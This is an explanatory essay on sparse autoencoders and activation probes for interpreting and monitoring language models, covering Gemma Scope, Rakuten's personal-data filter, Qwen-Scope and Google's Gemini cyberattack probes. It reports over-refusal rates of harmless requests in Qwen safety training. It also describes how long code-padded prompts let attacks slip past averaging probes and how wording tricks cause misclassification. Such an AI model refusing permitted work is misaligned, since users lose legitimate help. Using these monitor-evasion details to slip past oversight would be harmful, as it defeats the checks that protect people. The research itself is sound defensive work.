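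This experiment was one reason Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour, and the few successes against proper baselines seemed to come from narrow or artificial tasks. The team still saw some use for SAEs but thought researchers had put too much effort into them, and turned to other projects, including studies of models deliberately trained to deceive. The linear probe's success had surprised them as much as the SAE's failure, and they suggested that developers could already use such probes to monitor advanced models with little computation.

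### Discovery instead of detection

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data, a benefit that the scores do not reflect. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early version of the data, they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have done well just by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other accidental formatting differences before making the comparison, which helped the linear probe too.

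Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found labelling errors in CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar was often active on sentences labelled grammatical, and many of those sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. The team then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and their majority verdict contradicted a quarter of the labels. Language models make mistakes too, and native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check, but both figures suggest that many labels are wrong.

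These cases fit an argument in *Position* (2025), a response to the negative results. *Position* distinguishes tasks in which the researcher supplies a concept from tasks in which the method has to find one. Detecting harmful intent is a task of the first kind, and so are all the tasks that produced the negative results the paper reviews. An auditor who wants to know what is biasing a model's decisions, or a medical researcher who wants to know what in a patient's notes predicts an outcome, has no concept to start from and so cannot train a probe, but an SAE can at least suggest candidate concepts.

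Kantamneni and colleagues cast some doubt on this advantage by finding that linear probes could reveal the same flaws in the data. A linear probe also picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an SAE feature for punctuation had led the team to notice that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. In both cases, however, they turned to the linear probe after the SAE had shown them where to look. Because it is easier to confirm a suspected flaw than to find a new one, the comparison probably overstates how useful linear probes are. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed their question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

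Convenience also mattered. A researcher who uses a Gemma Scope feature can often look up a description of it on Neuronpedia, whereas a new linear probe comes with none. Kantamneni and colleagues count this existing infrastructure as a practical advantage of SAEs. The release created this advantage, which is separate from how good the features are.

The post by Smith and colleagues also drew an objection to its test from Sam Marks, who had used SAE features to stop a classifier of biographies from relying on gender. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is not a question about SAEs. He attributed perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value to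 discovering the unexpected, and hoped for more from cases like his own, where he knew that gender was a problem but had no labelled examples to isolate it with. He noted that even in his case, somebody later found that simply deleting gendered words worked well.

Marks added that a linear probe should not count as interpretability if its user only wants the classification and learns nothing from the direction it finds. Under that definition, the test result counts against interpretability in general, rather than favoring one of its tools over another. A company that runs probes on live traffic would then have adopted a classifier that reads activations and needs little compute, not an interpretability tool. The definition is reasonable, but it depends on what the user does with a probe, so the same probe could count as interpretability in a research group and not in a product.

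One of the Google DeepMind authors replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so doing much worse than other methods at this counts against SAEs, whatever the cause. But the author agreed that most of the attractive uses of SAEs were in discovery and suggesting hypotheses. Another participant questioned whether SAEs are the best tool even for that, since some alternatives need no access to a model's internals and others need no large upfront investment. Gemma Scope removes that investment, but only for people willing to study Gemma.

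### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, some months after lowering the priority of SAE research. The team openly mentions that decision in its post to fellow researchers, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that they went ahead because of a surge of work using SAEs to study how models reach their answers, and because of the quality of outsiders' work with the first suite. They also revised their list of open problems and were now less interested in new SAE designs and more interested in tracing computations across layers, debugging strange behaviour, and auditing games, in which investigators try to work out whether a model has a hidden goal.

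The team had stopped expecting better SAEs to transform interpretability, but it had always accepted that existing ones could help with exploration. The new suite is meant for that purpose, so it is less of a reversal than it may seem. It probably also took less staff time than the first suite. Callum McDougall did most of the work, adapting the earlier training code, and the paper has six authors, compared with ten for the earlier one.

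According to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | Every model and every tool |
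| Transcoders | Gemma 2 2B only | Every layer of every model |
| Tools that span several layers | None | Crosscoders for every model; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

Most of the additions serve circuit tracing, the method behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. Gemma Scope 2 comes with ordinary transcoders and with skip transcoders, which have one more term:

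ŷ = D f + d + S x

Here ŷ is the predicted MLP output, D f + d is the usual sum of features, x is the input, and S is a learned matrix. Part of what an MLP does is close to a fixed linear transformation of its input. The S x term models that part, so the features only have to describe the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding this term made the predictions more accurate.

Single-layer transcoders can still give a fragmented picture, because a model may build up one concept over several layers, and the transcoder for each layer will then find it separately. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders address this by treating several layers together. A Gemma Scope 2 crosscoder covers four chosen layers, and each of its features reads from one of them and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones. The cross-layer transcoder, which Google took from Anthropic's published work,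 applies the same idea to the MLP outputs of all the layers. McDougall and colleagues drew attribution graphs for Gemma 3 1B and needed fewer features with cross-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the model's answer.

The number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. This is probably why Google provides these tools only for its two smallest models, even though the announcement stresses behaviour that appears only in large ones. To save compute, the team started its multi-layer tools from SAEs it had already trained on single layers.

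The SAEs use Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls. A common fault of SAEs is that a general feature can fail to respond in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" may not respond to "short" because "short" has its own feature. Matryoshka training arranges the features in an order and trains the first few to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. Because later features cannot fill gaps in the smaller groups' reconstructions, the early features have to stay general. Smith and colleagues had cited this technique as an encouraging sign in the same post that announced their retreat from SAE research.

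Other changes came directly from that post. Smith and colleagues had recommended training an SAE on ordinary text first and then on some chat data, and Gemma Scope 2 does this for every chat model. They had also tried penalising features that are active on a large share of tokens, as such features are often hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues used a stronger version of the penalty, which let them remove all features active on more than 10% of tokens.

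McDougall and colleagues measured how well these SAEs reconstruct activations and how interpretable their features are, but did not repeat the earlier comparison with linear probes. It therefore remains unclear whether the SAEs would do better at detecting harmful intent. Their new list of open problems includes finding tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

### Who uses the weights

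Research use is well documented, though there are no good counts of it. Google's launch announcement for the second suite cites three studies that the first made possible, on hallucination, uncovering secret knowledge in models, and training safer models, but gives no totals for papers or downloads. The 113-dataset comparison and circuit-tracer's use of the transcoders are other substantial examples. Google has made such work easy to start. Its page for one set of the new weights, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, explains how to load them with SAELens, so outside users don't need Google's own code.

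Neither the launch announcements nor the technical papers report that Google or any other developer has used these weights to audit a commercial model or monitor live traffic. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that no audits took place than that no monitoring did, because companies have reason to keep monitoring quiet. Google also presented Gemma Scope as something other than a safeguard. In 2024, Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* introduced it as a way to see how Gemma 2 makes decisions, alongside ShieldGemma, a set of classifiers for filtering harmful text from an application's inputs and outputs.

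The weights would be of little direct use for auditing Google's main commercial models, which belong to the Gemini family, because an SAE trained on Gemma does not fit them. Google would have to train new SAEs, which would be expensive judging by Gemma Scope, and its own tests gave it little reason to do so for detection. A company that serves Gemma 2 or Gemma 3 to customers could use the weights as they are.

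Smith and colleagues suggest one way around the problem of fit. A dataset has the same flaws whichever model processes it, so a developer could run it through Gemma and use the released SAEs to look for accidental patterns such as the question marks. The developer could then correct the data and use it to train a probe on a larger private model. Gemma Scope would have contributed to the finished probe, but the product would contain none of its weights, and outsiders could not tell that it had been used.

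## Companies that run open-weight models

A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, can use an SAE that someone else has trained on that exact model, without changing it. If free SAEs lead to adoption, the effect should be easiest to see among these companies. The best-documented deployment, at the Japanese internet company Rakuten, runs an SAE on an open model, but its builders trained that SAE themselves even though free ones already existed for the same model. Alibaba, which has reported a wide range of uses for SAEs in developing its Qwen models, also trained its own.

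### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten offers AI agents to its customers and wanted to remove personal data from customers' messages before passing them to model providers. In 2024 it began working on this with Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and has Anthropic among its investors. Staff of both companies described the resulting filter in October 2025 in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. It had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese, and it had to be cheap enough to run on every message. Missing an item was worse than raising a false alarm. The team trained the filter only on synthetic examples to avoid using customers' real data.

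The filter runs a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, only to obtain activations, rather than reading those of the model that answers the customer. Goodfire calls this arrangement a sidecar. An SAE turns each token's activation at layer 12 into a set of feature strengths. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then labels the token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them.

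Any company can use a sidecar, even if its main model is closed. A sidecar adds the cost of running a second model, which a probe on the main model avoids.

Goodfire scored the detectors on whole items, such as a full address. An exact match means marking precisely the right tokens, and a partial match means marking at least half of them. Recall is the share of real items that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. F1 combines the two:

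F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose some messages contain 100 items of personal data, and a detector flags 98 items, 95 of them correctly. Its recall is 0.95, its precision is about 0.97, and its F1 is 0.96.

The SAE classifier's F1 was 96%. Llama 3.1 8B managed only 51% when the team prompted it to find the personal data and give the results in words, so its activations contained a lot of information that prompting did not bring out. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as the classifier when prompted, but cost roughly 10 and 500 times as much. (In Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a customer story, the lower figure is 15.)

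The SAE classifier had higher recall on Rakuten's real messages than any of the classifiers trained on raw activations, including attention probes, and its performance dropped less from synthetic to real data. Goodfire had not expected this, given the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Smith and colleagues. It offers several possible reasons. Its SAE had 8 features for every number in the activation, where most earlier studies used 32, and its classifier judged single tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. Language does seem to matter, because the SAE classifier had no advantage on synthetic data entirely in English. However, when the team deliberately corrupted some of the training labels, it usually had an advantage even in English.

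The advantage may not be general. SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations on detection tasks, including detecting personal data, according to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire.

The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama, as a conventional classifier for the same task. It did as well as the SAE classifier on exact matches and better on partial ones. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that the sidecar is easier to extend. Once it is running, another probe adds very little overhead and leaves the existing ones untouched, while a fine-tuned model needs more training or a second model beside it. That advantage applies equally to probes on raw activations. The SAE's distinctive benefit is that people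 can inspect its features to check that a classifier isn't relying on accidental patterns. Goodfire found the features very interpretable in early checks but did not publish those results.

Goodfire reports that Rakuten deployed the SAE classifier on its agent platform, the first known use of SAEs as a safeguard in a company's language-model product. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this claim, but Rakuten employees helped write the technical post, so the system probably did go live. The accuracy figures are harder to assess because the real messages are private and neither of Goodfire's accounts includes measurements from after the launch.

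### The free SAEs for Llama

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 SAEs and transcoders for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a year before Goodfire and Rakuten published their results. The team, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted to spare other researchers from training their own. For each of the model's 32 layers, they trained three SAEs and a transcoder, each in two sizes. The training text came from SlimPajama, a public and mostly English collection.

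Llama Scope's SAEs use TopK, a design from OpenAI. The encoder keeps the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero. With K = 1, the readings of 3, 4 and 5 in the earlier example become 0, 0 and 5. The researcher fixes the number of active features in advance, so the training loss needs no sparsity penalty. After training, He and colleagues replaced the TopK rule with a threshold, as in JumpReLU, so that a feature would no longer be set to zero merely because others were stronger.

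They also checked whether the SAEs would work under the conditions a deployer would face. On real chats with the instruction-tuned version of Llama, all the SAEs they tested except those at the last layer worked without significant loss. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length used in training, the reconstruction error over the final stretch was only 12% higher than on the training data. About 10% of the features they examined had no discernible meaning.

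Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* appeared in January 2025, with one SAE for each model. The SAEs built on earlier work in which the company trained an SAE on a million real conversations with chatbots.

Rakuten's filter uses a new SAE that Goodfire trained, rather than either of these. The new SAE is similar to one of Llama Scope's. Both read the vector leaving a layer of the same base model, and both have 32,768 features. Goodfire's earlier SAE was for layer 19, whereas the new one is for layer 12. Goodfire does not explain why it trained a new SAE, but the reason was probably language. It used a mixture of English and Japanese web text, whereas Llama Scope had seen little Japanese. The English-only "living room" feature in Gemma Scope shows how much the training language can matter.

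Cost probably mattered less. Gemma Scope was expensive because it involved training hundreds of SAEs, but a company with one detection task may need only one, and Goodfire already had the software and staff to train it. A free suite saves the most work for researchers who want to compare many layers.

Goodfire reused other people's methods. It adapted a published variant of TopK by changing how the SAE selects features when in use, and it followed a design from the research group EleutherAI for its attention probes. The filter also depends on free weights, but these are Llama's own.

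### DeepSeek R1 and Goodfire's hosted tools

In 2025 Goodfire also released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes one trained on a custom set of reasoning problems and another on a public mathematics dataset. Because few independent researchers could run a model as large as R1, the company also published databases of the texts that most strongly activated each feature.

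Goodfire first experimented with steering R1 by strengthening or weakening features. Steering failed from the first word of the model's reasoning and worked only after R1 had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire hypothesises that R1 had seen such openings so often in training that it treated them as part of the prompt. When Goodfire pushed some features too far, R1 unexpectedly returned to its normal behaviour before eventually becoming incoherent. Goodfire had not studied these early observations systematically, but they suggest that methods developed on ordinary chat models may need changes for reasoning models, even when an SAE fits.

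The Llama Scope paper mentions no use of Llama Scope by Meta, and Goodfire mentions no use of its SAEs by Meta or DeepSeek. This is weak evidence that the developers didn't use them, because a release announcement comes before anyone has had time to use the tools. Developers may also prefer to train their own tools, as a team at Meta did with transcoders. Companies that only run these models don't have to report what they download, so their silence about monitoring is weak evidence that they don't do it. Their silence about debugging is somewhat stronger evidence, because a successful case would make good publicity.

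Goodfire tried to make adoption even easier with Ember, a hosted platform that Balsam, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Goodfire Ember* (2024). It used the company's Llama SAEs and let customers find features and steer a model through an online interface without setting up an SAE themselves. According to Goodfire's customer story, Ember played a part in developing Rakuten's filter. But in February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the page for an earlier demonstration, saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. The notice gives no reason. The decision may suggest that demand wasn't strong, but start-ups also drop products when their plans change.

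### Alibaba's SAEs for Qwen

Alibaba released SAEs for its own open models in April 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, the largest with 35 billion parameters, and provides SAEs for every layer. According to Alibaba Cloud, the SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' own pretraining data, which outsiders do not have.

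The Qwen team wanted to show that SAEs could help to build models as well as explain them. One of its targets was a fault in which a model answering in English suddenly switches to Chinese. The team found that a feature for Chinese grew stronger over the tokens before the switch, and that subtracting this feature's direction made switching rarer. It then added a term to the loss used in fine-tuning, which penalises the feature when it is too strong on text in other languages:

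penalty = ReLU(z − α)

z is the feature's value before the SAE applies its cut-off, and α is the feature's average value on text in that language. If the average on English text is −2, a value of 3 gives a penalty of 5, and a value of −2.5 gives no penalty.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the penalty reduced the share of answers with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%. The reduction on Qwen3-8B was smaller, from 0.96% to 0.66%, and two rival methods did almost as well, both reaching 0.70%. The SAE method's advantage was clearer for unwanted Korean, where it reached 0.07%, compared with 0.22% for the better rival.

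Another fault was endless repetition, which seldom occurs during reinforcement learning and so is seldom corrected. The team could not suppress the features responsible, because they are also active when a model repeats something for good reason, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. Instead, it strengthened them while the model generated one of its answers to each training problem, so that the answer would be repetitive and the model would learn to avoid repetition. Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested, with mixed effects on other abilities. An earlier attempt to steer models towards better answers had not worked well, because it is harder to make a model reason correctly than to make it fail on purpose.

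The team also used SAEs to choose safety training data. It looked for safety-related features that the existing examples never activated, then had a language model write new examples to activate them. Qwen3-8B scored 77.75% on a safety test after training on 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples, compared with 71.75% after training on 8,000 real ones. Training on 120,000 real examples gave 78.75%, which seems to be the basis for Alibaba Cloud's claim that the method made training data roughly fifteen times more efficient. But the score averages performance on harmful and harmless requests, and the whole improvement over 8,000 real examples came from the harmless ones. With the synthetic examples, the model wrongly refused 20.5% of harmless requests instead of 34.5%, while harmful requests succeeded slightly more often, 24% of the time instead of 22%.

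The team flagged a text as toxic if any of a few selected features was active anywhere in it. This rule had an F1 score above 0.90 in English, but reusing the English features worked less well in languages very different from English. *Qwen-Scope* includes no comparison with a linear probe.

This is still research use, although it is closer to a product than most. The Qwen team trains the models itself, and it chose to work on faults that users would notice. But it ran the experiments on research versions, and it does not claim that any released Qwen model was trained with these methods. It leaves monitoring for deception, jailbreaks and hidden objectives to future work.

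Companies that run Qwen can download the same SAEs. According to Qwen's documentation for one set, SAEs trained on a base model usually suit its later versions too, as He and colleagues found for Llama. The documentation also prohibits using interpretability tools to "interfere with model capabilities" except for scientific research. A filter that only reads activations seems to be allowed, but a company might hesitate to steer Qwen in a commercial product.

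New model releases also limit how long a suite stays useful. Qwen-Scope does not cover Qwen3.8-27B, so someone outside Alibaba trained SAEs for all 64 of the model's layers and released them as *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. They trained each SAE on about 110 million tokens of programming text, a fraction of what Alibaba used. They built the suite to select features for training a draft model, a small model that speeds up a larger one by guessing its next tokens.

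## Google's activation probes in Gemini

Because Gemini's weights are private, Google could reuse other researchers' methods but not their trained components. In a January 2026 paper, Kramár and colleagues tested published probe designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The standard designs failed on very long prompts, so they redesigned the step that caused the failure. Google then drew on this work when it deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. None of the classifiers in the paper uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

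### Why a probe

Google trains Gemini to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár and colleagues consider current refusal training too easily bypassed to be the only defence. Monitoring adds a second defence, and a probe needs much less compute to do this than another language model would.

A language model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 70 billion multiplications to process one token. If its activations are lists of 8,000 numbers, a linear probe adds only 8,000 more multiplications. Google's probes are larger, but the team estimates that they still use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need for the same job.

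Cyberattacks were an obvious target for Google's probes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists cybersecurity as one of four areas in which the company thinks future models are most likely to cause severe harm. But attackers are hard for a classifier to distinguish from harmless users. A student asking how a famous data breach happened uses much the same vocabulary as an attacker, and both sound a little like programmers asking Gemini ordinary coding questions.

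### How a long prompt hides an attack

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several code repositories. Training on prompts that long is expensive, so the team trained its probes on short prompts and tested whether they also worked on long ones. To build the long tests, they took short requests, some harmful and some not, and surrounded each with related open-source code until the prompt neared the maximum length.

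The standard probes missed most of the long attacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. An attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

The fault lies in how these probes combine their readings of individual tokens. In Google's version of the attention probe, a small neural network first compresses each token's activation. The probe then computes two numbers for the token: v, which is high if the token looks harmful, and s, which determines how much the token counts. For a prompt of n tokens, the output is a weighted average:

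f = (e^(s₁) v₁ + … + e^(sₙ) vₙ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

A probe can have several "heads", each with its own way of computing v and s, and it adds up their outputs.

Kramár and colleagues tried two replacements for this average. Their MultiMax probe ignores s and takes the highest value anywhere in the prompt:

f = max(v₁, …, vₙ)

Their rolling-means attention probe computes the weighted average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. If m₁₀ is the average over tokens 1 to 10, m₁₁ the average over tokens 2 to 11, and so on, then:

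f = max(m₁₀, m₁₁, …, mₙ)

For example, suppose that ordinary tokens have v = −1 and s = 0, that the ten consecutive tokens of a harmful request have v = 5 and s = 5, and that a probe raises an alarm when f is above 0. If the request is in a 20-token prompt, the plain average is (50 − 10) / 20 = 2, which raises the alarm. If it is in a million-token prompt, the plain average is (50 − 999,990) / 1,000,000, or almost exactly −1, which does not.

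The attention probe gives each harmful token e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. That is enough in the short prompt but far too little in the long one, where the ten harmful tokens have a combined weight of about 1,484, compared with 999,990 for the ordinary tokens. The last column of the table shows a third case, a harmless prompt of a million tokens in which a single token has v = 4.

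| Probe | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.00 (alarm) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.96 (alarm) | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| MultiMax | 5.00 (alarm) | 5.00 (alarm) | 4.00 (false alarm) |
| Rolling means | 5.00 (alarm) | 5.00 (alarm) | −0.50 |

MultiMax detects an attack however long the prompt is, but in a million-token prompt, any one of the tokens could cause a false alarm. The rolling-means probe responds only to several suspicious tokens close together, so a single misread token does not trigger it.

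A MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and a version with twice as many heads flagged 82.14% of them. The rolling-means probe missed 3.03% of the attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax as a fix for attention probes that raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results the attention probe had the opposite problem, flagging none of the long harmless prompts and missing most of the attacks.

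Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixed it. The probe then missed 1.34% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the team had to write a system to move them in and out. Google could afford this for one small classifier, but the expense matters more to a team that wants to try hundreds of designs, as this one did.

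### How good the probes are

A useful detector must almost never flag harmless prompts. On short prompts, the rolling-means probe caught about 91% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a probe with those rates would raise about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones per million prompts.

Kramár and colleagues therefore scored each classifier with a weighted error that punishes false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily:

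error = (50 × false alarms on ordinary prompts + 5 × missed attacks + 2 × false alarms on harmless security questions) / 57

Each term is an average over several test sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, the three averages are 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, so the error is (25 + 57.5 + 33.8) / 57 ≈ 2.04%. The same formula gives the linear probe an error of only 6.18%, even though it missed 59% of attacks on average. These errors are good for ranking classifiers but are a poor measure of how many attacks get through.

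| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
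| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |

The team selected the rolling-means attention probe for its further experiments. It performed nearly as well as the two larger Gemini models, Flash and Pro, and clearly better than the smallest. In one sentence of the paper, the team claims that a variant of this probe "outperforms all LLMs", but the variant's error of 2.50% was worse than that of both Flash and Pro.

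The claim may be left over from an earlier draft. At first the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With the original weights, the selected probe scores 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. But the ordinary attention probe also scores 0.94%, despite missing 92% of long attacks, and the team changed the weights because a probe could miss so many attacks and still score well. Whether a probe beats a language model here depends on how much weight one gives missed attacks.

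The differences near the top of the table are also uncertain. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Another 100 runs could easily have produced a different winner. The selected probe reliably beat the older designs trained on the same short prompts, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between it and the AlphaEvolve probe. They do not recommend one design over all others.

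AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it wrote and tested about 2,500 designs, and early on it independently found one very similar to MultiMax. Kramár and colleagues describe the resulting probe as trained only on short prompts, which is true of its weights. But AlphaEvolve received feedback on some long prompts while it searched for the design, so the comparison slightly favors this probe.

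### The cascade

Since a language model is more accurate and a probe far cheaper, it makes sense to use the language model only where the probe is unsure. In Google's cascade, the probe's score f decides what happens to each prompt, according to two thresholds:

- if f is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes
- if f is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags it
- if f falls in between, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides

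With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a prompt scoring −4 would pass, one scoring 6 would raise an alarm, and one scoring 1 would go to Flash. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to Flash, which costs more.

In the best setting the team found, about 8% of prompts went to Flash, and the error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. (An appendix puts the share at about 3% for the same setting.) Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, which means the probe's answers were more reliable than Flash's on the prompts where the probe was most confident. Since combining the two reduced the error, they must make different kinds of mistakes. The researchers estimate that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap for most of the settings they compared.

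At every budget, pairing the probe with Flash in a cascade gave a lower error than pairing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more than Flash.

### Where the designs came from

Others invented the attention probe and the cascade before Google used them. Cascades go back at least to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, which used a quick test to discard most of a picture before applying slower ones. Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the attention probe as a baseline in their study of 113 datasets, where it helped to show that SAEs added little. Research on Gemma Scope thus contributed to Gemini's safeguards through the attention probe rather than through SAEs.

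It spread partly through its creators, since Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda worked on both papers. Kramár and colleagues also reran their designs on some of the study's datasets, using the open model Gemma 2 9B. The plain attention probe was among the best in these tests, with a typical AUC of about 0.98, compared with about 0.95 for logistic regression. It seems to be a good default when the prompts in use resemble those in training. Public datasets of short texts would not have revealed its trouble with long prompts.

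The idea of averaging over a moving window came from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025). LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, funded the project. The researchers wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used GPT-4o to write the training examples, trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and posts about mental health.

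McKenzie and colleagues' best probes had an average AUC above 0.91. They performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as classifiers, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither was good enough to act on alone, but that a probe could flag conversations for a closer look. They also found some simple ways to make the probe misclassify text. For example, it classified a question about leaving a building through the emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency".

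They also built a cascade, but it works differently from Google's. It sends a language model a fixed share of conversations, those with probe scores closest to the median, and averages the two scores instead of using the language model's alone. For most of the language models they tried, the cascade was as accurate as the model alone, at a half to a third of the cost.

The moving-window probe did not do well in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, so designs that took every token into account did better. Google needed a local average because it was looking for a short harmful passage in a large amount of irrelevant code. It shortened the window from 40 tokens to 10 and added attention weights. A published method can therefore be useful even when it does badly in its first test, provided the paper reports the failures along with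 the best design. The two projects are also connected through Arthur Conmy, whom McKenzie and colleagues thank for his advice and who later proposed the Gemini project.

The use of several heads came from Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose, who described it in EleutherAI's *attention probes*, an August 2025 blog post published with free code. On two small Gemma models, attention probes mostly performed only about as well as whichever simpler probe suited the dataset, though eight heads generally did better than one. The Rakuten filter's attention probes also followed EleutherAI's design, so work on two commercial systems had drawn on the post within a few months.

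In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published work on probes, including a cascade and a linear probe that takes the highest value of a running average over the tokens. Kramár and colleagues used the linear probe as one of their baselines. On Google's tests, it caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

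### What Google had to build

All of this reached Google as ideas and formulas rather than code. EleutherAI released code, as did McKenzie and colleagues, but the Gemini paper does not mention using it, and neither release would have saved Google much work. A footnote links to Engels's code from the earlier study, but only to document which version of Gemma that study used.

The data took more effort to prepare. Cybersecurity specialists wrote or collected short attack requests and harmless questions that resemble attacks, then labelled them. The team generated conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several messages, and similar ones that stay harmless. For ordinary prompts, it used real Gemini traffic with personal information removed, which no outside group could have obtained. It trained the probe on traffic from one Google product and tested it on traffic from another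 to see whether it would still work in a different setting.

The paper lists only 3,175 training examples, 41 of them multi-turn attacks. The test set was much larger, including over 33,000 ordinary short prompts and 17,000 jailbreaks, because false alarm rates below 1% are hard to measure on a few hundred examples. The test data was weakest for long attacks, where only 436 of 2,147 remained after the researchers removed those that reused requests found in the training data.

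The probe infrastructure drew partly on Google's earlier interpretability work. The team ran Gemini once over the data, saved the activations to disk, and trained every probe from the saved copies, as Gemma Scope's builders had done with their SAEs. A probe could therefore be trained on a machine too small to run Gemini. János Kramár, who wrote Mishax for the Gemma work, also built much of the foundation for the probe experiments, and Tom Lieberum, the first author of *Gemma Scope*, is among those thanked in the acknowledgements for engineering tools. The probe work did not use the trained SAEs, but the practice of storing activations and the people who knew how to do it at scale seem to have carried over from Gemma Scope.

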